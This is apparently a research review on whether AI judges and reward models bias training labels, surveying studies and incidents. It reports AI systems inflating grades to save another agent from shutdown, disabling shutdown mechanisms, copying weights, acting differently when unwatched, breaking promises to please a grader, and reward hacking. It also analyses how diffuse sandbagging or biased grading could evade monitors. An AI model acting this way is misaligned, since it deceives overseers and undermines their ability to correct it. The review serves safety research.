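A biased verdict has much less effect when a developer uses it only to rank models. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always shows the trait and the other never does. The judge gives the first 52% of the wins. Over 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so that win rate is four standard errors above 50%, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the first model was better.

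The conclusion would be wrong, but the lead would be only two percentage points, or about 14 points on the Elo scale that many public rankings use, because counting wins doesn't amplify a bias as training does. The lead equals the bias multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the two models show the trait, so it shrinks when those rates are similar. If one model shows the trait in 55% of its answers and the other in 45%, the lead falls to 0.2 percentage points, less than half a standard error.

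### Reward models that exaggerate slight preferences

A reward model turns a slight imbalance in its labels into a consistent preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests for this effect in five surface features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models, the labels favored an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time, and an answer formatted as a list over one that wasn't 65.5% of the time.

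The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers, producing pairs that differed mainly in one feature. They scored the pairs with four reward models trained on that dataset and, for 100 pairs per feature, took the majority preference of three people. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favored features that people mildly disliked. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

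Some of this exaggeration comes from how a reward model works. If the labels favor jargon 54:46 and the reward model fits them exactly, it gives jargon a small bonus, so the answer with jargon always wins in a pair that differs only in jargon. A test that counts wins will then show a much stronger preference than the labels contain. The finding is still real, because training also responds to which answer scores higher.

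The reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did the people, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. The reward models also chose sycophantic answers about as often as the people did. But three commercial models acting as AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

To test whether the labels were responsible, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further with added examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. This is fairly good evidence that labels can create and remove such preferences. It doesn't show how an assistant would change, because the researchers didn't train one and their pairs were rewritten answers to single English questions.

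Shapira and colleagues tested the next step, from reward to behaviour. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. They then applied best-of-N selection. Increasing N made sycophantic answers more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and rarer on the others. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but can't confirm its predicted size, because nobody had measured how biased the original labels were.

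### A judge that passed on its favorite animal

Magistrali and colleagues come closest to testing the whole chain from a biased AI judge to a trained model. They asked whether a judge could transmit a preference for an animal by grading text unrelated to animals. They prompted a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to continue lists of numbers, and it wrote five continuations for each prompt. A second copy of the same model judged the continuations.

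The researchers derived the judge's verdicts from the probabilities it assigned to each continuation, instead of asking it to state a choice. They measured each probability twice, once with an instruction saying, for example, that the judge loved cats, and once with a neutral instruction. The continuation whose probability the cat instruction raised most became the preferred answer, and the one it raised least became the rejected answer. Separate runs used lions and pandas instead of cats. In the control condition, both instructions were neutral. In the swapped condition, the researchers reversed the labels, so that training should push the model away from the animal.

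The first model was trained in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers and doesn't use the rejected ones. DPO uses both. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. DPO needs no separate reward model, but under its assumptions it has the same optimum as training on a reward with a KL penalty.

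The researchers then asked each trained model, in many wordings, to pick its favorite of five animals, and recorded the probability it gave each one. After DPO with the normal labels, the preference for cats was 5.47 points higher than in the control model, and with the swapped labels it was 7.87 points lower. For lions, the changes were +9.51 and −3.73. The changes were small for pandas, at +0.29 and −1.07. The table gives the total difference between the normal and swapped models. It also covers a second round, in which each trained model wrote new continuations for the judge to grade.

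| Target animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

A second round strengthened the effect for all three animals under supervised fine-tuning, as the calculation for repeated rounds suggests, but weakened it for all three under DPO. The paper's abstract mentions only the strengthening. The DPO results are a reason to doubt that a bias always grows with repetition, but the comparison is loose because the calculation is for a trait that appears in the answers, and here the answers were lists of numbers.

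The most important limitation is that the judge's bias decided every label, so none reflected an honest verdict about quality. The researchers also kept only the two most extreme of the five continuations. The study shows that preference labels can carry a hidden bias into a model, but it does not test a small bias among mostly honest labels. A two-point bias would be far weaker, and the experiment gives no way to estimate how much of the effect would remain.

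The results also became weak and inconsistent when the judge answered in text, as judges normally do. The judge saw two continuations and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". When the judge's love of the animal came only from an instruction, the normally trained model preferred that animal more than the swapped model did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The bias should have pushed these figures above 50%, so all three went in the wrong direction. Judges whose bias came from earlier training produced the expected effect for lions and pandas (58–84%), but not for cats.

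These failures are weak evidence about traits that are visible in the answers, because a model can learn from labels to end its advice with an offer of more help much more easily than it can learn to love cats from lists of numbers. But they count against the idea that an ordinary judge can transmit any preference through unrelated text. Transmission failed even though the judge and the student were copies of the same small model, which earlier work had found strengthens this kind of transmission.

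### Accidental biases at OpenAI

In two incidents at OpenAI, biased rewards changed products that many millions of people used, though neither involved a judge with aims of its own. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

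OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the case above in which an honest preference against a trait competes with a bias in its favor. If the reward that restrains a bias is weakened, the bias can prevail without getting any stronger.

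OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The episode is therefore better evidence that a harmful change in behaviour can pass ordinary checks than that a bias of any particular size caused the change.

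The other incident has a clearer cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without those words.

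Nobody intended to reward mentions of goblins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A mention was nearly 80 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which rewarded answers containing the word became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins often although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

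A 175% increase multiplies a rare word's frequency by 2.75. According to the formula, at β = 0.1, a reward that favored the word in just 52.5% of otherwise equal comparisons would be enough to produce such a rise. This only illustrates the scale, since OpenAI has not published its β or the size of the score difference, and its reward may not have come from comparisons. But the incident is a real case of a reward for style spreading an unintended habit through several models over months. The habit was also unusually easy to notice because anyone can search for the word "goblin". A tendency to encourage reliance on AI would be harder to detect, since no single word identifies it.

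### Models that learn to please the grader

In the calculation, a model picks up a judge's bias one trait at a time, because answers with the trait get slightly higher rewards. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. It might then adopt a judge's preferences in situations where the judge had never rewarded them, including preferences for traits the model had rarely or never shown.

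Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in OpenAI's o3. They took four checkpoints from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. For another, they implied the reverse. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents said the grader preferred, the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

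The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

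The researchers also tested a conflict with higher stakes, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its previous level, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

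This suggests that strong training could spread a biased judge's preferences further than the formula predicts. But the documents stated the grader's preferences plainly and repeatedly. A model trained on verdicts with a two-point bias would have to infer the judge's preference from a pattern that is hard to see in a few thousand labels. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model can do that.

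It is also unclear how general the result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that a tendency to please the grader depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

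## Do present AI judges let things other than quality change their verdicts?

Things other than quality do change present AI judges' verdicts, often by several percentage points. Researchers have shifted verdicts by telling judges what low scores would lead to, by making another model's survival depend on the grade, and by showing judges answers from related models. The first two kinds of experiment are most relevant to sabotage, because a scheming judge would need similar information about its situation. The third mostly reveals judges' habitual preferences, but these are the biases most likely to affect ordinary grading.

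### Telling a judge what low scores lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge grades differently when it is told what will happen to the model it is grading. They assembled 1,520 answers to prompts from three benchmarks. The HarmBench and WildGuard prompts are meant to elicit harmful content, while the MT-Bench prompts are ordinary questions. The answers were divided equally among sound answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers, and subtly flawed ones. A subtly flawed answer might explain which household chemicals react dangerously but leave out every safety warning.

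Three judges labelled each answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, producing 18,240 verdicts. The neutral prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added one claim: that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently removed from use, or that models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users. The answers were the same under every prompt, so differences between answers can't explain a change in the verdicts.

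The judges changed most on the flawed answers. The table gives the share of flawed HarmBench answers that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The paper emphasizes DeepSeek-R1's fall from 33.1% to 23.3% under promised deployment. A safety filter using that judge would catch almost a third fewer flawed answers. However, some of the leniency was correct. Qwen wrongly called 10% of the sound HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral prompt, and 7.3% under each of the other prompts.

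The average shift was much smaller than the headline figure, and most of it came from HarmBench. Each combination of judge, type of answer and consequence gives one comparison with the neutral prompt. On HarmBench, unsafe ratings fell in 30 of the 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, they fell in 16, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 7. The paper counts 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, but this includes those with no change, and its detailed tables show only 46 falls. Unsafe ratings fell by about 1.6 percentage points on average across all 72. But the averages the paper gives for each judge and consequence range from 2.2 to 3.5 points.

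Of the 62 comparisons that changed, 46 were falls. That would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because each judge's results for all three consequences use the same neutral verdicts as a baseline. If a judge happened to be unusually strict on the neutral run, it would look lenient under all three consequences. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, whose settings made its output vary between runs.

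The experiment also had no control condition that added a notice of the same length about something irrelevant. Each notice about consequences began by describing the evaluation as a monitoring program, a critical audit or a decision about deployment, so the judges may have been reacting to an official-sounding notice, whatever consequences it announced.

### Softness or strategy?

Over the same 72 comparisons, unsafe ratings fell by an average of 2.2 points under the threat of retraining, 1.3 under the threat of removal and 1.2 under the promise of deployment. A general softening whenever the prompt mentions high stakes fits these results better than a motive to protect either the graded models or users. A judge that wanted to protect the models should have been most lenient when a low score meant permanent removal. A judge concerned for users should have become stricter, as Gupta and colleagues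 had predicted, when a high score would put the model in front of millions of them.

The MT-Bench results, which the count of 72 leaves out, make a protective motive even less likely. DeepSeek-V3 called refusals of these ordinary questions unsafe 55.0% of the time under the neutral prompt and 66.3% when low scores meant removal. It presumably used "unsafe" to mean unhelpful, but the harsher verdicts would still have hurt the model facing removal. When the prompt promised deployment, the same judge became more lenient toward flawed MT-Bench answers, calling 61.3% of them unsafe, down from 73.8%, which is a larger shift than the one the paper emphasizes.

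The false labels in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues look more strategic, since they became much rarer when the researchers reversed the stated consequence. Gupta and colleagues ran no condition in which a high score would harm the graded model. Such a condition would have helped to distinguish a lenient judge from one that is protecting the model, because only the protective judge would turn strict.

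Gupta and colleagues also claim that the bias leaves no sign in a judge's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning, and they report that none of its 4,560 traces mentioned the consequences. They searched the traces for keywords such as "retrain", "shut down" and "my verdict will", so they could have missed a paraphrase. The list also included "consequence", "permanently" and "production", which a judge could easily write when discussing an answer about dangerous chemicals. It is surprising that no trace contained any of these words, so the search may not have worked as intended. The paper's detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. The evidence that verdicts shifted is stronger than the evidence that the reasoning showed no sign of it.

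### Grades that decide whether a model survives

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave judges a more vivid reason to be lenient. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as agents at a fictional company. Each model learned from files or notes about its past relationship with another AI agent. That agent would be shut down if the model did its assigned task faithfully. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown.

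Two of the scenarios involved false grades. In one, the model summarized a year of financial data for the other agent and assigned a grade from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In the other, the model scored 20 of the agent's outputs against a benchmark with a pass mark, and the researchers had made the outputs bad enough to fail. Some of these tasks were mathematics or factual questions, so anyone with the answers could have checked those marks.

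Models inflated grades to keep the other agent above the threshold. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its private notes that this would raise the score enough. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*, GLM 4.7 most consistently chose to mislead when it protected another agent. Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was.

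The study's best-known percentages measure behaviour other than misgrading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials with an agent it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied such an agent's weights to another server in up to 97%. A model willing to change a setting or copy a file might not be willing to give a false score, so these figures don't show how often a judge would do so.

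Some models objected openly. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal leaves the developer without a verdict, which is much less dangerous than a false one. Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a smaller experiment in which four models faced shutdown decisions. Their behaviour fell into three patterns: strategically overriding the instruction, refusing on principle, and complying fully. Protecting other models is therefore common but not universal.

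A separate group repeated the main experiments in 2026 with five of the original models, running each combination of model, scenario and relationship about 50 times. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to agents that had been cooperative. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash in its own unchanged setup, perhaps because Google had changed the model behind the interface.

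The replicators then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference between how much the models protected the human and how much they protected the AI. This counts against the idea that models lie out of loyalty to other AIs, and fits better with a reluctance to harm any colleague. Potter and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models overgeneralize a lesson about avoiding harm from safety training. They also suggest role-play, imitation of training data and a genuine drive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know which explanation was right.

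The models often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were disobeying. In the replication's tests, when Kimi K2.5 copied another agent's weights, 99% of its reasoning traces noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. More reasoning made copying more common in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

These false grades were concentrated failures, in which a single report decided the outcome. The judge also knew whom it was grading, what the pass mark was and what would happen if the score fell below it. A judge that labels training data usually sees two anonymous answers and has no pass mark to aim for.

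The same motive could in principle produce a diffuse bias. Suppose a model wins 49% of 10,000 comparisons and needs 50% to stay in use. A judge protecting that model would have to change only 100 verdicts, and it could choose them all from close pairs. In a test of 20 outputs, each output is worth five percentage points, so a judge couldn't make a change that small. Potter and colleagues' results make the motive more plausible, but they don't show that a judge would act on it through thousands of slightly biased verdicts.

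### Answers from a judge's relatives

A judge can also be biased when it has been told nothing about the consequences of its verdicts. Many models now train on text written by other models. If a developer uses the same model to write the training text and to grade the trained model, the judge may favor answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for this bias.

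Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a small model, one on each large model's answers. The large models judged these "students" against one another on two sets of open-ended questions, totaling 1,305. They ran the experiment twice, once with Mistral 7B as the small model and once with Qwen 2.5 14B.

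The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, but in 40% when Gemini judges. The mean is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The score averages this 20% with the corresponding figure for Gemini's student. Because the score is relative to the mean, a score of 20% for two about equally good students means that each judge's win rate for its own student is ten percentage points above the mean of the two judges' figures.

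With the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With the Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Every large score involves Gemini. In a head-to-head comparison, the score measures how far two judges disagree, so it doesn't show which of them is partial. Gemini alone may have favored its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar tastes. The results show a strong effect for some pairs of judges, but they don't show that every judge favors its students.

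A judge's partiality weakened as its relationship to the student's teacher became more distant. Li and colleagues tested this with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when other models from the same series judged them, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score also rose steadily with the share of the student's training text that came from the judge, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

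The judges did not seem to recognize whose answers they were favoring. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students' answers evidently differed in ways that affected the judges' verdicts.

Much of that difference came from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style while keeping their meaning. The score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and the score for the Llama and Gemini students fell from 18.8% to 14.6%. Partiality was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming. By the earlier classification, this is an unintended systematic bias. It is strongest where a deliberate bias would also be easiest to hide, so a preference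 for one model's style in matters of taste would be poor evidence of sabotage.

### Separating favoritism from real quality

A judge may vote for its own answer without favoritism, either because the answer is better or because the judge can't tell that it is worse. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference using questions on which the judge had given the worse answer. They measured how often the judge voted for its own answer, and how often it voted for a replacement from another model that was also worse than the alternative. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

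Across nine datasets and 16 models, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the preference for their own answers that earlier methods had measured. On a reading test, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time and was 6.5 percentage points more likely to vote for another model's wrong answers.

Some judges did have a real bias, including on a set of open-ended requests called AlpacaEval. Gemma 2 9B chose its own answers 43.5% of the time when those answers were worse, and 22.9 points of this remained after the correction. In the Qwen family, the remainder grew with model size, from about zero for the smallest versions to 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. However, AlpacaEval has no answer key, and a panel of three other AI models decided which answer was worse. If a judge's standards differ from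 the panel's, and its own answers fit its standards better, part of the remainder could reflect that difference rather than bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from other models in their own family, using Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers.

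Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. For example, they tested whether Qwen's answers did better with Qwen's judge than with the other three. The estimated bias was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Checking only whether Qwen's judge supports Qwen's answers more than other answers gives the wrong result, because Qwen's answers may be the best. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi had none.

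This average overstates how far a judge would depart from a neutral one. It compares each judge with three others that each favor a rival family and so support the answers in question less. Measured against the mean of all four judges, the average advantage is about 5 points.

Differences in quality don't seem to explain the effect. Two human annotators labelled 400 of the pairs without knowing which model had written each answer, and agreed on 266. Accounting for their shared verdicts did not reduce the estimated family preference. Their agreement was only moderate, so the check could have missed smaller differences in quality, but it doesn't rely on any AI's judgment.

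Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar, in that they could easily have written it themselves. The researchers recorded how probable each judge found the text it was grading. Per word, judges found text from their own family about twice as probable as text from other families. Accounting for this in the statistical model reduced the family preference by 61%. But something else could make the text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, and nobody varied predictability while keeping quality the same.

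The order of the answers had an even larger effect. Swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma judged. Random error alone can't produce rates above 50%. If a judge chooses its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma must therefore often have chosen by position. Overall, the judges favored the answer they saw first.

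Awuni and colleagues handled this by counting a pair as a tie whenever the winner changed with the order. That cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the estimated preference was 21.1 points. Those pairs are a selected group in which steadier judges count for more, so the figure isn't a better estimate of the average. It does suggest that a bias can look small partly because a larger, unrelated one obscures it.

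### Newer judges and false labels

Most of the judges in these studies of kinship date from 2024. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in prose style, they had the models choose sentences instead of writing them. Each of ten models chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

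After accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Before these adjustments, several models appeared to favor themselves. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, though most other judges also liked Kimi's selections. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower.

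That result depends partly on the exclusion, since the bias was statistically significant with all ten judges. A second analysis kept all ten but let the degree of self-preference differ between judges. It found no significant average effect, although the judges varied considerably. The average can be near zero even when one judge favors itself and another does the opposite, so a developer who relies on a single judge needs to know that judge's own bias.

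In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The label had a significant effect on the scores, but the true source did not. Selections scored about 4.9 on average when labeled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labeled as another model's. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

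This is consistent with the evidence that judges favor writing by related models, because Chae and colleagues had removed prose style, which was probably much of what the judges in the other studies were responding to. Their results suggest that newer judges have little general tendency to favor their own choices when they don't know the source. A developer can fairly easily keep labels from affecting verdicts by withholding them. Style is harder to remove, and it is often part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

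### What shifts of this size do in use

Several percentage points are a lot in public rankings. Awuni and colleagues found that their 6.7 points exceeded eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The two measures differ, so this compares only their scale. More directly, when one judge on a panel came from the same family as a candidate, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed from those of a balanced panel.

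The effect on training is less direct. Both answers in a training pair often come from the same assistant, so a preference for one model family can't favor either answer. A preference for familiar text still could, because one answer will usually be closer to what the judge would have written. Training on many such verdicts might then pull the assistant toward the judge's style.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that a judge's preferences can reach a model through verdicts alone and then raise the grades that the same judge gives it. In one variation, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers, and their students trained on those choices with DPO. The preference leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students imitated answers their judge had written. The effect is small and comes from one pair of judges. A developer who checked progress with the same judge would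 see some improvement that other judges' grades would not show.

In *Context Over Content*, the judge's leniency helped flawed answers more than sound ones. Under the neutral prompt, DeepSeek-V3 called flawed HarmBench answers unsafe 24.7 percentage points more often than sound ones. When the prompt said that high scores would lead to deployment, the gap fell to 15.9 points. Leniency that favored every answer equally would do little harm in training, but a reward based on these more lenient verdicts would distinguish less sharply between flawed and sound answers.

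A two-point bias would therefore not stand out among the biases judges already have. In each of these experiments, the judge responded to something immediate, such as a notice in its prompt, a colleague's file, a label or a familiar style. Potter and colleagues came closest to observing a judge with an aim, but their models gave false grades only so that one agent would survive in one task. None of these studies followed a judge through many unrelated tasks to see whether its errors served the same long-term end.

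## How likely is a judge to bias its verdicts on purpose?

Deliberate bias is probably rare or absent in present AI judges, but the evidence for this is indirect. The closest published assessments concern models that might quietly do poor work on safety research. These assessments rate the risk as low mainly because the models show no sign of a stable hidden aim. They express much less confidence that anyone would notice deliberately poor work from a model that had one.

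### What the judge would need

The judge in the landlord example needs to have the same aim in every verdict. Developers normally send each pair to the judge in a separate call, and the judge remembers nothing of earlier calls. The aim must therefore come from the model's weights or the judging prompt, which all the calls share.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes two ways a model can have a dangerous goal. A model with a coherent misaligned goal pursues it across a wide range of ordinary interactions. A model with context-dependent misalignment adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and doesn't act to further or hide it elsewhere. Anthropic considers its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, but expects such behaviour to be uncommon.

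A developer may use the same grading instructions for a million pairs. If something in those instructions brought out a misaligned aim, it could do so in every call, even if few other prompts would. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, for example, judges gave false labels after reading in the prompt what the labels would be used for.

The judge must also tell which answer serves its aim. That is easy if it wants people to rely on AI, because an offer of further help is visible in the text. It is much harder if the judge wants future models to share its values, because two answers to a question about a landlord have little to do with that. Each wrong guess also cancels a right one. If the judge reverses 20,000 verdicts and guesses the useful direction 75% of the time, 15,000 reversals serve its aim and 5,000 work against it. That leaves a net effect of 10,000 verdicts, which reduces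 the bias from two percentage points to one.

Finally, the verdicts have to affect something the judge cares about. A judge usually can't see whether a verdict will train a model, rank one or go unused, but sometimes the consequences are obvious. To check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 detailed information about each task and asked for a score out of 100. Apart from a few tasks where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. Anthropic uses this result to support its claim that Opus 4.6, the next model, is unlikely to have dangerous goals. Nothing suggests that the scores were dishonest, but a judge with a hidden aim could easily have seen why they mattered.

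### Why copies could act alike without communicating

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make similar choices when given similar pairs of answers and instructions. If each verdict leans slightly toward the answer that encourages reliance, the total will lean the same way without any communication between copies.

Safeguards that make it hard for copies of a model to share plans do little against a preference that every copy already has. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that a complex plan could not easily reach hundreds of copies unnoticed, because the copies communicate through text that automated monitors or employees can see. The same barrier limits the spread of any unusual information that triggers misalignment. This argument is reasonable for a plot in which different copies must take different steps, but it doesn't apply to copies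 that already share an aim, because they don't need to communicate it.

Each biased verdict also takes very little planning. Anthropic rates each route to serious harm by how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It describes planting a security backdoor (a hidden weakness in computer code) as low in frequency and high in complexity, and diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly weak work many times, as high in frequency and low in complexity. Biased grading resembles sandbagging in this respect.

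A model's difficulty with elaborate deception is therefore less reassuring when the model is a judge. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report describes SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmless task while secretly completing a harmful one. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task, which is good evidence that it would have struggled to hide a long plot. But a judge choosing between two answers may not need to write anything about its motive. The April 2026 report acknowledges that low-level sandbagging is also simple enough that a model probably wouldn't have to reason about it in words.

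### Reasons to expect honest verdicts

The benefit to the judge would be slow and uncertain. Its verdicts might train a reward model, which would help train an assistant, and later training might then change that assistant again. Months afterward, the assistant might encourage slightly more reliance than it otherwise would, and by then the developer might have replaced the judge. This would be worthwhile only to a judge with an aim that extended far beyond the grading task. For such a judge, even a small chance of success might be enough, because it gives up almost nothing by biasing a verdict on a close pair.

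The aim would also have to survive the judge's own training, which would tend to remove it if it made the model worse at its tasks. Training would be less likely to remove an aim that affected only near-ties, but something would still have to create it. Anthropic argues that its training tasks are generally too narrow to reward power-seeking directly. It considers the most plausible source of a dangerous aim to be reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, because the habit might generalise into something worse. Anthropic greatly expanded reinforcement learning for Opus 4.6 but found no significant increase in reward hacking, apart from a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

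Attempts to create misaligned models give some further reassurance. Anthropic's researchers found that a model made misaligned through reward hacking misbehaved inconsistently from one setting to another. Models they trained to lie about certain information readily admitted it when pressed. In another project, they used heavy-handed training to instil a coherent hidden objective, then needed intensive additional training to stop the model from confessing it. A stable, secret aim therefore seems hard to produce by accident. However, most of these experiments used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 is more capable and coherent.

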